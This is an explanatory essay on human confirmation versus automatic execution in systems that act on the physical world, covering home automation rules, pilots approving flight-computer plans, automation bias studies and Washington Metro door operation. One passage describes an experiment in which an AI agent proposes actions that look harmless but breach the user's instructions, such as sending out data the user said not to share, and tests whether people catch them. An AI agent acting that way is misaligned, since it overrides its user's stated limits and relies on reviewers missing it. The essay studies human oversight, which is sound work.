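# Human Confirmation or Automatic Execution in Systems That Act on the Physical World

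## What it means for a machine to ask before acting

Many machines act on the physical world without a person operating them. A thermostat lights a boiler, a relay disconnects a power line, and a driverless taxi pulls out into traffic. The designers of such a machine have to decide whether it acts as soon as the conditions for acting are met or first asks a person to approve the action. Asking takes time and labour, and the person may give the wrong answer. A machine that acts at once relies on what its designer believed about the world when writing the rule, and the world may have changed since. Engineers have made this choice in different ways in aviation, rail, medicine, process plants, power grids, robotaxis and AI-run industrial control.

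### A heating rule and its assumptions

A home heating system might follow the rule "if the living room is below 18 degrees, turn on the heater". In *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications*, Manca, Paternò and colleagues divide such a rule into a trigger, which activates it, and an action, which it carries out. The trigger can be an event (the temperature falls below 18), a condition that lasts for some time (the temperature is below 18), or a combination of them. If a resident switches the heater off by hand at 17 degrees, a rule triggered by the event does nothing until the room has warmed above 18 and cooled below it again, while a rule triggered by the condition may switch the heater straight back on.

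Whoever writes the heating rule assumes that the windows are shut, the sensor measures the air in the room, and no other device is working against the heater. These design-time assumptions don't appear in the rule. The runtime conditions, meaning the actual state of the house when the trigger holds, may be quite different. If someone has opened a window on a January morning and the sensor correctly reads 16 degrees, the heater comes on, but the heat escapes outside. If the sensor has slipped behind a curtain, against cold glass, it may read 15 while the room is at 22. The heater then comes on and stays on, because the reading hardly changes.

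Another rule can do the same damage even when every device works properly. *Context-dependent Explainable Daily Automations* (Gallo, Maenza and colleagues, 2025) describes a home where one automation opens the windows when the air quality is poor and another turns on the heaters at 18 degrees. Each does what its author wanted, but on a cold day, stale air causes the windows to open, the room cools, and the heaters turn on while the windows are still open.

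A resident asked "turn on the heater?" could refuse in all these cases, but only if they knew something beyond the sensor reading. Someone in the room can see the window, but someone at the office sees only the reading of 15 and has every reason to agree. Asking a person can filter out bad proposals, but it cannot help when the system fails to propose a needed action. If the sensor is stuck at 21 in a freezing house, the trigger never holds, the system proposes nothing, and the result is a missed action, meaning one that is needed but comes too late or never.

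### Four arrangements

Under confirmation, the system proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. Under a veto, the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time. Under an override, a person stops or reverses an action the system has already begun. Under full automation, the system acts as soon as its trigger condition is met, and nobody has a practical chance to intervene. Override and full automation both begin with automatic execution, meaning that the system acts without asking first.

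Confirmation and veto look similar on a phone screen but have different results when nobody replies. If the phone is on silent, a heater that requires confirmation stays off, while one subject to a veto comes on. The designer therefore chooses whether a missed message risks a cold house or wasted heat. Override is of little use unless someone can undo the action. Switching a heater off again wastes only a little gas, but closing a valve does not refill the tank it emptied.

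Researchers have ranked arrangements like these since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed a scale of "levels of automation", with a person doing everything at one end and a computer doing everything at the other. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworked the scale in 2000. *Automation*, a chapter in Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta's textbook on human-computer interaction (2025), reproduces the ten levels of that version. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers options or a suggestion. At level 5, confirmation, the computer performs the task if the human approves. At level 6, the veto, the human has a set time to object before the computer acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It reports every action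 at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only what it selects at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

The scale has no separate level for override, because its upper levels describe what a person learns about the machine's actions and leave out whether the person can stop them. Override fits best at level 7, where the person at least learns that the machine has acted. Full automation covers level 10, and also levels 7 to 9 when the person who is informed cannot act on the information.

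The 2000 framework also splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. A heating system that asks for approval still measures the room by itself, and the resident's answer may rest entirely on that measurement. The framework's main criterion for choosing a level of automation is the effect on human performance, followed by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. These criteria are sensible, but they don't give a designer a way to calculate the right level. Tests based on time and cost partly provide one.

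### The time budget

Confirmation is possible only if a person can answer before the answer stops mattering. The time budget is the time between the trigger and the moment when acting no longer helps. Everything that has to happen must fit inside it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time budget

The time needed to act includes the time the equipment takes to have an effect. Suppose a family will be home in two hours and wants a warm living room. A message asking whether to turn on the heater goes unnoticed for 20 minutes, the decision takes one minute, and the heater needs an hour. The total is 81 minutes out of 120, so there is time to ask. If the message goes unnoticed for an hour, the total is 121 minutes and the room is not ready in time. A garage door closing on a child leaves only a second or two, which is too short to ask a parent, so the door has to reverse by itself.

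A designer can give people more time to answer by having the system ask earlier, say at 19 degrees instead of 18, but it will then ask more questions, many of them about rooms that would never have cooled to 18 anyway. A veto involves a similar trade-off, since the window has to be long enough for a person to notice and decide but short enough for the action to still be useful. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejects short veto windows for choosing targets because they leave no time for doubt and reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's solution and not look for information against it. A person may therefore have enough time to press a button without having time to check anything first.

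### When asking is worth its cost

Where there is time to ask, asking may still do more harm than good. Whether it does depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the triggered action is wrong
- W, the cost of a wrong action
- d, the share of wrong actions that the person catches
- f, the share of right actions that the person refuses
- R, the cost of refusing a right action
- D, the average cost of asking, in delay, labour and lost output (the friction)

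If the system acts at once, it pays p·W per trigger on average. If it asks, it pays D every time. On top of that come the wrong actions that the person approves, which cost p·(1 − d)·W, and the right actions that the person refuses, which cost (1 − p)·f·R. Asking is cheaper when

p·W > D + p·(1 − d)·W + (1 − p)·f·R

The wrong actions that get past the person happen under either arrangement, so they drop out, which leaves

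p·d·W > D + (1 − p)·f·R

On the left is the harm that the person prevents. On the right is the friction plus the harm that the person adds.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose one triggered action in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01) and a wrong action costs 1,000 units. The person catches half of the wrong actions and refuses 2% of the right ones. A refusal costs 50 units, and asking costs 1. The table shows the result for these numbers, and then for a lower p and a lower d with everything else unchanged.

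| Values | Harm prevented, p·d·W | Cost of asking, D + (1 − p)·f·R | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | 5.00 | 1.99 | Ask |
| p = 0.001, d = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Act at once |
| p = 0.01, d = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.99 | Act at once |

Acting at once becomes the better choice if the rule is more reliable or the person is less attentive. When p is 0.001, the rule makes few errors for the person to catch. If d is 0.1 instead, the rule is wrong as often as before, but the person approves nine out of ten wrong actions. Acting at once is then the better of two poor choices, and a designer would do better to fix the rule or give the person better information. In this example, the two options are equally good at a p of about 0.004, or one wrong action in 250, or at a d of about 0.2.

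Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how many replies arrive within the time budget. Suppose one reply in ten comes too late, and the system then does nothing. This blocks right and wrong actions alike, so f rises from 0.02 to 0.118 and d from 0.5 to 0.55. The harm prevented rises slightly, to 5.5, but the loss from asking more than triples, to about 6.8, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Average reply times can hide this problem completely, because it comes from the slowest tenth of replies.

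The formula includes no downside to refusing a wrong action, and it uses averages, which are a poor guide where a single wrong action could kill someone. It also compares confirmation only with acting at once. Where a person can easily override the action, W is smaller. At a W of 100, the harm prevented in the first row of the table falls from 5 to 0.5, and asking beforehand is no longer worthwhile.

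The larger difficulty is that p and d vary with circumstances, even for a single rule. For the heating rule, p goes up on the first warm days of spring, when people open windows and forget to close them. The value of d is high when the resident is in the room and close to zero when the resident is on a train and has only a faulty sensor's reading to go on. A designer who measured both in January and built the results into the product would be adding another design-time assumption, that the values stay the same.

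p and d can also get worse together. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable still expect that operator to take over in abnormal conditions. In those conditions, a rule's assumptions are most likely to fail, so p is high, and the operator has the least practice and often the worst information. ICRAC cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which people whose role was to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. An estimate of d based on operators' general competence, rather than their record on the machine's actual errors, will therefore probably be too high.

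### Why authors cannot foresee every conflict

Adding a condition to a rule works well when there is only one rule and the problem is known. If the problem is an open window, for example, the rule's author can add "and the windows are shut". Research on home automation gives several reasons why writing better rules does not work in general.

*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes how rules that run at the same time can have unexpected consequences even when each one is correct on its own. Checking each rule separately therefore misses these problems, and the number of pairs to check rises from 45 with ten rules to 435 with thirty. Gallo and colleagues distinguish direct chains, in which one rule's action triggers another, from indirect chains, which pass through something in the environment such as the room temperature. Someone who reads the rules carefully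 can find a direct chain. The chain from the window to the heater is indirect, and whether it happens depends on the weather. Gallo and colleagues found that common home automation tools, including Home Assistant, IFTTT and Alexa routines, gave users no help with such problems.

The standard way to settle a conflict in advance is to give each rule a priority and apply the higher-priority rule. Manca and colleagues object that this works only if users can set suitable priorities at design time, when they may be unable to predict which conflicts will occur at runtime. Assigning distinct priorities to a large set of rules would also take a lot of work. As the heating example shows, no fixed ranking of fresh air and warmth is right every day, because a resident with a cold wants a different ranking from one who has just burnt dinner.

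Adding conditions to a rule can prevent a wrong action but also make the system miss actions it should take. In one of Gallo and colleagues' example repairs, the window rule gains two conditions, so poor air now opens the windows only when the heaters are off and it is warmer than 22 degrees outdoors. The heaters and windows no longer work against each other, but in a cool climate the windows will now stay shut for most of the year, however bad the air gets.

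Much of what happens in a house also falls outside its automation rules. Chi, Zeng and Du, in *Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes*, criticise earlier work for examining only automation apps, when residents also use voice commands, phone apps and their own hands, often with more than one vendor's platform in the same home. An app's settings also matter as much as its code, which is the same for every customer. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, in *Protecting Smart Homes from Unintended Application Actions*, give the example of an app that locks the door after a delay the user chooses. If the user chooses a long delay, the door stays unlocked for that time, possibly with nobody at home.

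Most people who write home automations are amateurs. In *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied forum threads about Home Assistant and found many people struggling to write automations correctly. Professional engineers in a power company or an aircraft factory have better tools and more time, so the rate of plain mistakes in home automation is weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes. The argument about combinations and changing conditions applies much better to their systems, since it does not depend on a lack of skill.

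### One-time exceptions

If the people who write a system's rules cannot foresee every conflict, and asking about every action is too burdensome, the system can ask only when it predicts a problem. *FortClash* (Coppers, Vanacken and Luyten, 2022) describes a system of this kind for homes. It collects what information it can about the near future, simulates the home's rules ahead of time and checks the result for conflicts. Residents see a conflict before it happens and can settle it then, for instance by changing when or how a single action runs, without changing the rule itself.

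This helps with both tests. An early warning lengthens the time budget, because the resident gets the question before the trigger holds. It also concentrates the questions where p is high. In the invented example with p at 0.001, asking every time was not worthwhile. If a forecast flags one trigger in a hundred, and half of all wrong actions are among those it flags, p rises to 0.05 within the flagged group. Asking there prevents 25 units of harm and adds a loss of about 2. Averaged over all triggers, the loss is 1.00 for always acting at once, 2.50 for always asking, and 0.77 for asking only about the flagged triggers. The gain depends on the quality of the forecast. If it flagged triggers at random, p would stay at 0.001 in both groups, and asking about the flagged ones would not be worthwhile.

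*Mediating Conflicts in the Near future of IoT* (Van Ginneken, 2020) describes uCoRe, an earlier prototype app from the same research group at Hasselt University, which sorts predicted conflicts into three types. The software handles the first two, loops and redundancies, without asking the resident. In a loop, rules keep triggering each other, and the software lets the loop run once before stopping it. In a redundancy, several rules order the same action, and the software carries out one of the orders. The third type is an inconsistency, where one rule turns a light on and another turns it off. The software cannot determine what the resident wants, so it asks. The resident can let one action go ahead, "snooze" the other, or replace both with a new action.

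Van Ginneken tested the app on ten people, who each tried to solve five conflict scenarios both with the app and by editing the rules. They solved 50 out of 50 with the app and 24 out of 50 by editing rules. The app's score is inflated because it solved three of the five scenarios automatically. In the other two, which involved inconsistencies and required people to decide something, they solved 20 out of 20 with the app and 9 out of 20 by editing rules. That is still a large gap, but the sample was very small, and rule editing was at a disadvantage because participants did it in a shared text document with no guidance on which devices or actions were available. Perhaps more telling, participants were willing to trust a solution for the occasion at hand, but when Van Ginneken asked about applying it every time the conflict came back, four said that for the inconsistency scenarios it would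 depend on the situation.

The app had trouble limiting an exception to one occasion. The timing of predicted events can change (a resident gets stuck in traffic and comes home an hour later), so Van Ginneken tied each exception to the device and the conflicting actions but not to the time. The exception could then still apply if the conflict moved from five o'clock to six. It could also apply the following week to a conflict that looked the same but needed a different answer. If a new forecast no longer contained the conflict, the app dropped the exception without telling the resident, who might come home expecting a light to be on.

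## Airline pilots asked to approve the automation's plans

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots and found that they often let wrong proposals through. They did so even though airline pilots ought to have a high catch rate (d in the earlier inequality), since they know their aircraft and will be on board if a proposal is wrong.

Air traffic controllers issue crews clearances, such as instructions to descend to a certain altitude or to cross a point on the route at a given height. Pilots of modern airliners usually enter these into the flight management computer, which stores the route and its required altitudes, and the autopilot flies the result. At the time of the experiment, aviation planners wanted controllers to send clearances by data link, as digital messages that could go straight into the aircraft's systems. The pilot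 would then approve a plan instead of typing it in. Researchers call this confirmation "management by consent".

### Eight descents, each with a conflict

Each pilot flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to a series of clearances. Every descent contained a different conflict, so a pilot who understood what was about to happen had a reason to refuse the proposal or step in. Olson and Sarter examined how pilots' detection of these conflicts varied with the type of conflict, time pressure and display design.

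An earlier conference paper, Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), defines the conflicts and describes the displays, which presented information either as text or graphically. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unacceptable. It may break a regulation, clash with another restriction on the flight, or be impossible, as when a controller tells an aircraft at 10,000 feet to "descend" to 12,000. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the aircraft's systems carry it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want, for example by doing more or less than the pilot expects.

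*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a system that does more than the pilot asked. When a 757 pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight management computer also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. Its designers reasoned that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But sometimes the controller only wants the aircraft to move to a parallel runway and still expects it to meet every restriction. Unless the pilot notices the deletion, the aircraft then misses a required altitude.

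The pilots in the experiment often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Trust also mattered, according to Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), which appears to report the same experiment. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, perhaps because they assumed that a controller would not send a bad clearance. Low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection, although one would expect distrustful pilots to check more carefully. This is evidence against the idea that designers can fix the problem just by telling people to be suspicious.

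### Why extra actions go unnoticed

Olson and Sarter's explanation is that pilots had trouble predicting what the systems would do, and that the systems gave them poor feedback.

Predictions matter because pilots use them to decide where to look. Olson writes that crews in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all the instruments and now check particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. This should work reasonably well when a system does too little, because a pilot who looks for a new altitude will see that it is missing. When a system does too much, the pilot finds everything they were looking for and can miss the extra change. After a runway change, for example, a pilot who sees the new runway in the computer has no particular reason to check whether the change also removed altitude restrictions.

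In the simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error. Olson blames the page's cluttered display of similar-looking numbers. The computer can also show only a small part of its data at once, so a pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and then remember which page it is on.

Pilots also miss changes that the main display highlights. A typical airliner has about 25 autoflight modes, which determine how the automatic systems control thrust, direction and height. When the mode changes, a green box appears briefly around the mode indication. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a 2004 report in which Boeing researchers found that 30–40% of these changes go undetected.

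Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely to detect the data-link system's inappropriate behaviour than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that this group had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough in service to make up for it.

Pilots whose system loaded clearances directly into the flight management computer and autopilot controls had a poorer idea of the aircraft's current state, and they were less likely to notice that the impossible "descend" clearance gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or in the wrong way, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they thought was faulty. Entering a clearance by hand takes time, but it probably also makes the pilot think about the number. Olson also cites research in which automation had the opposite effect, freeing pilots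 from the details of control and giving them a better picture of the route and the hazards around it. The effect on awareness therefore depends on what the pilot does with the time saved.

### What pilots prefer

The 206 airline pilots in one survey strongly preferred automation that asks for their confirmation before acting, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards automation that starts actions on its own when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Of these pilots, 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

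The shift fits the experiment, in which pilots checked proposals worst when they were short of time. But if the automation acts first, the pilot still has to notice a wrong action, using the same displays and expectations, and then undo it.

Overriding the automation can be hard. Many of the surveyed pilots said it was too easy, too difficult, or both. In another survey that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding concerned reprogramming the automation, not taking manual control. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot quickly, but getting it to fly a different plan takes several correct entries, perhaps during a busy descent. That extra effort may discourage people from correcting a machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones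 when doing so took extra work.

The survey is good evidence of what pilots want, but weak evidence that confirmation gives it to them. A pilot who approves a plan without noticing that it deletes the altitude restrictions does not control the descent, even though the pilot could have refused the plan.

### Stepping in only when something goes wrong

The main alternative to approving every action is management by exception, in which the system runs by itself and a person intervenes only when something goes wrong. In the 1990s, planners proposed this for air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, while controllers watched for trouble. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods asked practitioners to resolve an imagined incident in this future system.

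Four controllers, a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot looked at a still image of a radar screen. It showed two crossing streams of traffic and one aircraft that had lost its radio. The aircraft had reported starting a climb just before its altitude reporting also failed, so nobody knew its height. The participants disagreed about where it would go.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once and spacing them five miles apart. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble", and a third that the spacing might be twice what they needed. They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre, but one controller said the messages would be a distraction during an emergency. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic, which might make matters worse. A general warning would not help much unless they knew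 what the silent aircraft would do, and in the end one of them asked, "do we have to do anything?"

Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers could not decide when to intervene without also deciding how many aircraft to control and how tightly. Early on, a controller doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so he or she has to restrict many, with little evidence to justify the delays. Waiting brings better evidence but uses up the time needed to act on it, and the controller then has to give detailed orders to a few aircraft in a situation that is already getting worse.

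Dekker and Woods think an alarm with a fixed threshold does not solve this, because someone still has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the alarm interrupts the controller before there is much to go on, and if it is too high, the controller has to take over in a crisis. Controllers also can't easily learn from experience when to step in. If they do so early and nothing happens, they can't tell whether the intervention worked or was unnecessary. Dekker and Woods recommend that the automation continuously show how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the person can look into a growing difficulty before taking over.

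The study shows that the dilemma can arise, but not how often it would. A small group of participants talked through a system that did not exist, using rules they had just learned. Their failure to agree is more striking because they had no hard time limit, but controllers with years of practice in such a system might have developed routines for a lost radio. Dekker and Woods say that training could not remove the dilemma. Their argument is plausible, since evidence takes time to arrive, but the experiment did not test controllers trained in the new role.

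### Later experiments on catching wrong proposals

Researchers now run similar tests with AI systems in place of flight computers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person judged 12 proposals, half of them bad. Some of the bad ones looked harmless in isolation, such as a request to send a file to an approved auditor when the agent had built the file from raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. The reviewer's problem is much like that of a pilot with an implementation conflict, because the fault lies in a step the system took along the way.

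Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

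People shown more information caught more of the bad proposals, but they took about twice as long and refused more good ones. It is less certain that organising the facts helped. After adjustment, the rate of wrong approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last display than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With the best display, people still approved almost a quarter of the bad proposals.

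*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which richer displays changed how often participants followed an AI's advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. The advice was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%, so they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Asking a person can therefore add errors as well as remove them, as happened when a remote worker gave a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus.

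The strongest evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines comes from people who had already formed their own opinion. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and deepfake detection. People who were right kept their answer in 80% of cases when the AI then gave a wrong one, but people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 34%, which suggests that, if anything, they trusted themselves too much.

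A pilot approving a flight plan, by contrast, may have a view of where the aircraft should go, but has usually not worked out independently what the computer will do to every stored altitude. The pilot therefore has no separate answer to compare with the proposal. This is probably the main limit on applying Berger and colleagues' result to confirmation. A possible remedy is to get the person's answer before showing them the machine's.

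Berger and colleagues tested a version of that remedy in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across the datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. However, it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be impractical in a busy descent. It also did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because the AI's wrong answer counted as a vote and the second person often agreed with it. The method was more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but an average gain offers little reassurance where one wrong action could be fatal.

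Adding a second person is of limited help in the cockpit as well. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors when confirming entries, because both pilots understood the situation and the automation in much the same way.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, but how much is unclear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that 236 cadets at the West Point military academy were less prone to automation bias than comparable members of the public in a target identification task. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing any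 advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These were experts doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise alone does not explain why some groups resist bad advice.

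The newer experiments confirm that people, including skilled ones, approve many wrong proposals. They also limit the older result by showing that how many errors people catch depends heavily on what they can see, whether they have their own answer and how much work a correction takes. Time pressure may also matter. It clearly hurt the 757 pilots' performance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that its effect may differ between tasks.

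### From the simulator to the airliner

Olson and Sarter's experiment has an advantage over most of these studies because its participants were pilots of the aircraft type and had to fly while they checked. Its comparisons are more useful than any single catch rate. The same pilots faced both kinds of conflict, so differences in skill between pilots cannot explain why implementation conflicts were harder to detect. But there were only eight descents, each with its own conflict. If the ones in which the automation did too much happened to have the worst displays, the displays would account for some of the difference.

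Pilots might catch more or fewer of the automation's errors in real flights than in the simulator. They might catch more because the data-link system in the experiment was only a proposal, and years of daily use might have taught them how it tends to behave. They might catch fewer because every descent in the experiment included a conflict, while an airline pilot may approve hundreds of correct plans before a wrong one appears. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Pilots are therefore likely to scrutinize a reliable system less than the one in the experiment.

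The rarity of errors also affects how to read a refusal rate, because when few proposals are bad, most refusals may be of good ones. Suppose Hossain and colleagues' figures for the short description held in a system where one proposal in a hundred is bad. Out of 10,000 proposals, people would refuse 45 of the 100 bad ones and 825 of the 9,900 good ones. With the best display, they would refuse about 76 bad ones and 1,400 good ones. People would probably refuse fewer of both once they learned that the system was usually right. An experiment in which half the proposals are bad cannot show how many fewer.

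There is evidence that the same difficulties occur in airline service. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia accepted an unexpected change of approach that left them short of time. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight management computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards that beacon while descending among mountains, and Olson reports that the crew took almost a minute to realise the mistake. The aircraft hit high ground. The crew had entered the instruction themselves rather than approving a machine's proposal, but they too were under time pressure and did not expect what the computer did. Accidents like this do not show how often pilots catch such errors, because a wrong plan that a crew cancels rarely leads to an investigation.

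## Washington Metro train doors: operator's button or automatic opening

A pilot approving a flight plan has to foresee many changes, but a subway train operator opening the doors only has to know whether the whole train is at the platform and which side the platform is on. A mistake can let a passenger step out onto the tracks. On the Washington Metro, automatic equipment determined both until April 2008. For more than fifteen years after that, operators made the judgement themselves and opened the doors with a button. Automatic opening returned on the Red Line in December 2023 and on the other lines in July 2024. Because the same railway has used both methods, their delays can be compared and, less exactly, their errors.

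### Why Metro switched the automatic doors off

In early 2008 the automatic system opened doors on the side away from the platform four times in 100 days. According to DCist, a local news site, Metro blamed electromagnetic interference from upgrades to its power substations, which were meant to let it run more eight-car trains in place of six-car ones. The Washington Examiner's *Metro operators to open doors manually* quotes Dave Kubicek, then the assistant rail chief, who blamed the added power together with ageing equipment and older railcars calibrated for a certain configuration. The system's design assumed certain electrical conditions around the trains, and Metro changed those conditions when it upgraded the power supply to run longer trains.

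Metro compared the four errors with about 22 million door openings in those 100 days, which makes the fault look rarer than it was. That is around 220,000 openings a day, but METRO Magazine's *DC Metro begins testing automatic doors on passenger trains* (2019) reports just over 20,000 "open doors" commands each weekday. Metro's figure probably counts every car or every door separately. If service in 2008 was similar, trains made about two million stops in that period, and the system opened doors on the wrong side about twice per million stops.

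After Metro disabled automatic opening on 14 April 2008, a different mistake became more common, with operators opening the doors before the rear cars had reached the platform. This happened five times in the first 16 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro operators jumping the gun on opening doors* (2008). Metro had recorded eight such openings between January and mid-April, so the rate rose about fourfold. Metro counted 13 off-platform and wrong-side openings for the year, but anonymous employees put the total at 33. Operators who switched between six- and eight-car trains several times a shift forgot which they were driving and left the last cars in the tunnel.

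General manager John Catoe defended the decision by arguing that operators would make fewer errors with practice, while the electrical fault would get worse. Errors did become less frequent. The Washington Examiner's *Train operators opening doors too soon* reported 23 that year by early August, only three of them since the start of July. Metro had also given operators placards reading "8" and told supervisors to remind them of their train's length, so practice may not be the only reason for the decline.

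Metro expected to finish fitting new electrical parts by January 2009, but the automatic doors stayed off. After a collision near Fort Totten station killed nine people that year, operators also took over driving the trains. METRO Magazine attributes the long shutdown of both automatic systems to reliability problems and "overriding safety priorities".

### Look, wait, press

Under the manual procedure, an operator stopped at the correct marker, put their head out of the cab window to find the platform while keeping their hands at their sides, and only then pressed the button. After Fort Totten, Metro told operators to bring trains of every length to the front of the platform, so they no longer had to remember the number of cars. In 2012, it added a five-second wait between stopping and opening the doors.

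*Metro's 5-second policy adds delay without solving problems*, an article on the local transport and planning site Greater Greater Washington, objected that the five-second wait still relied on the operator thinking clearly. It noted that in manual mode the doors would open wherever the train was stopped, even outside a station. On the London Underground, by contrast, if a train has not detected a platform, the operator must press an override button before a second button will open the doors.

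Metro's button was a weaker safeguard than confirmation, where a wrong action requires both the machine and the person to fail. London's system gives a similar benefit because equipment checks the operator's action. The Metro train neither proposed an action nor checked the operator's, so a single mistake by the operator could open the doors on the wrong side. Wrong-side openings continued after the five-second rule. Greater Greater Washington's *Another train operator opened doors on the wrong side of the tracks* describes one in May 2017 at Rhode Island Avenue, an elevated station.

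### Manual checks that failed

Investigation reports on such events from the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent oversight body, show several ways the manual check can fail.

In May 2022, an operator at Stadium-Armory station stopped a six-car train with two cars still in the tunnel. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *WMSC Commissioner Brief* (2022) describes how the operator looked out of the window, opened the doors, closed them about 41 seconds later, and reopened them with the train in the same place. Looking out of the front cab shows which side the platform is on but is a poor way to judge whether the last car has left the tunnel. Supervisors had checked this operator five times that spring and found no problems.

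A year later, an operator at Archives station opened the doors on the wrong side of the train for six seconds, then drove on without reporting it or checking the tracks for fallen passengers. A fare-collection technician reported the error, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Door Operation at Archives Station* (2024). Some errors of this kind were probably never recorded.

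The most instructive case of manual opening happened at Glenmont, at one end of the Red Line, on 1 July 2023. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Door Operation* (2024) reconstructs it from the train's data. The operator stopped in the right place and about five seconds later pressed the correct button, for the left side. The doors did not respond at once because the operator had not pressed a "train berth" button, a step missing from Metro's instructions for manual opening on this type of car. Five seconds later the train's systems began to allow door operation. After another five seconds the operator pressed the right-side button, and the doors opened on the side away from the platform. They stayed open for more than a minute with passengers aboard, but nobody fell.

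The operator, who had qualified a week and a half earlier, said they had opened the doors by accident while cleaning the cab. Metro attributed the event to inattention. The data are at least as consistent with a new operator pressing the correct button, getting no response and trying the other one. In either case, the system could tell that the train was allowed to open its doors, but it let the operator open them on the side with no platform.

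At the same station in August 2023, another operator had adjusted a door circuit breaker and worried about having done something wrong. To show a supervisor that everything worked, the operator meant to open and close the doors on the platform side but pressed the button for the other side. At Stadium-Armory that November, a supervisor signalled a train to stop early so that its operator could change trains a little faster. The operator instinctively opened the doors with five cars in the tunnel. Both errors came just after a break in routine.

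### How the automatic doors came back

For automatic opening, transmitters on the track send the train its exact location. Once the train has stopped and the equipment has confirmed that it is "berthed", or fully in position at the platform, the doors open on the platform side. That side is fixed at each station, so no one needs to work it out at every stop.

A log from Rockville station in December 2024 shows the door-opening sequence on a 7000-series train. The operator pressed the train-berth button about a second before the train stopped. About five seconds after the stop, the train-protection system sent a command to open the left side, and the doors opened 0.3 seconds later. The operator still pressed a button, but the equipment chose which side to open.

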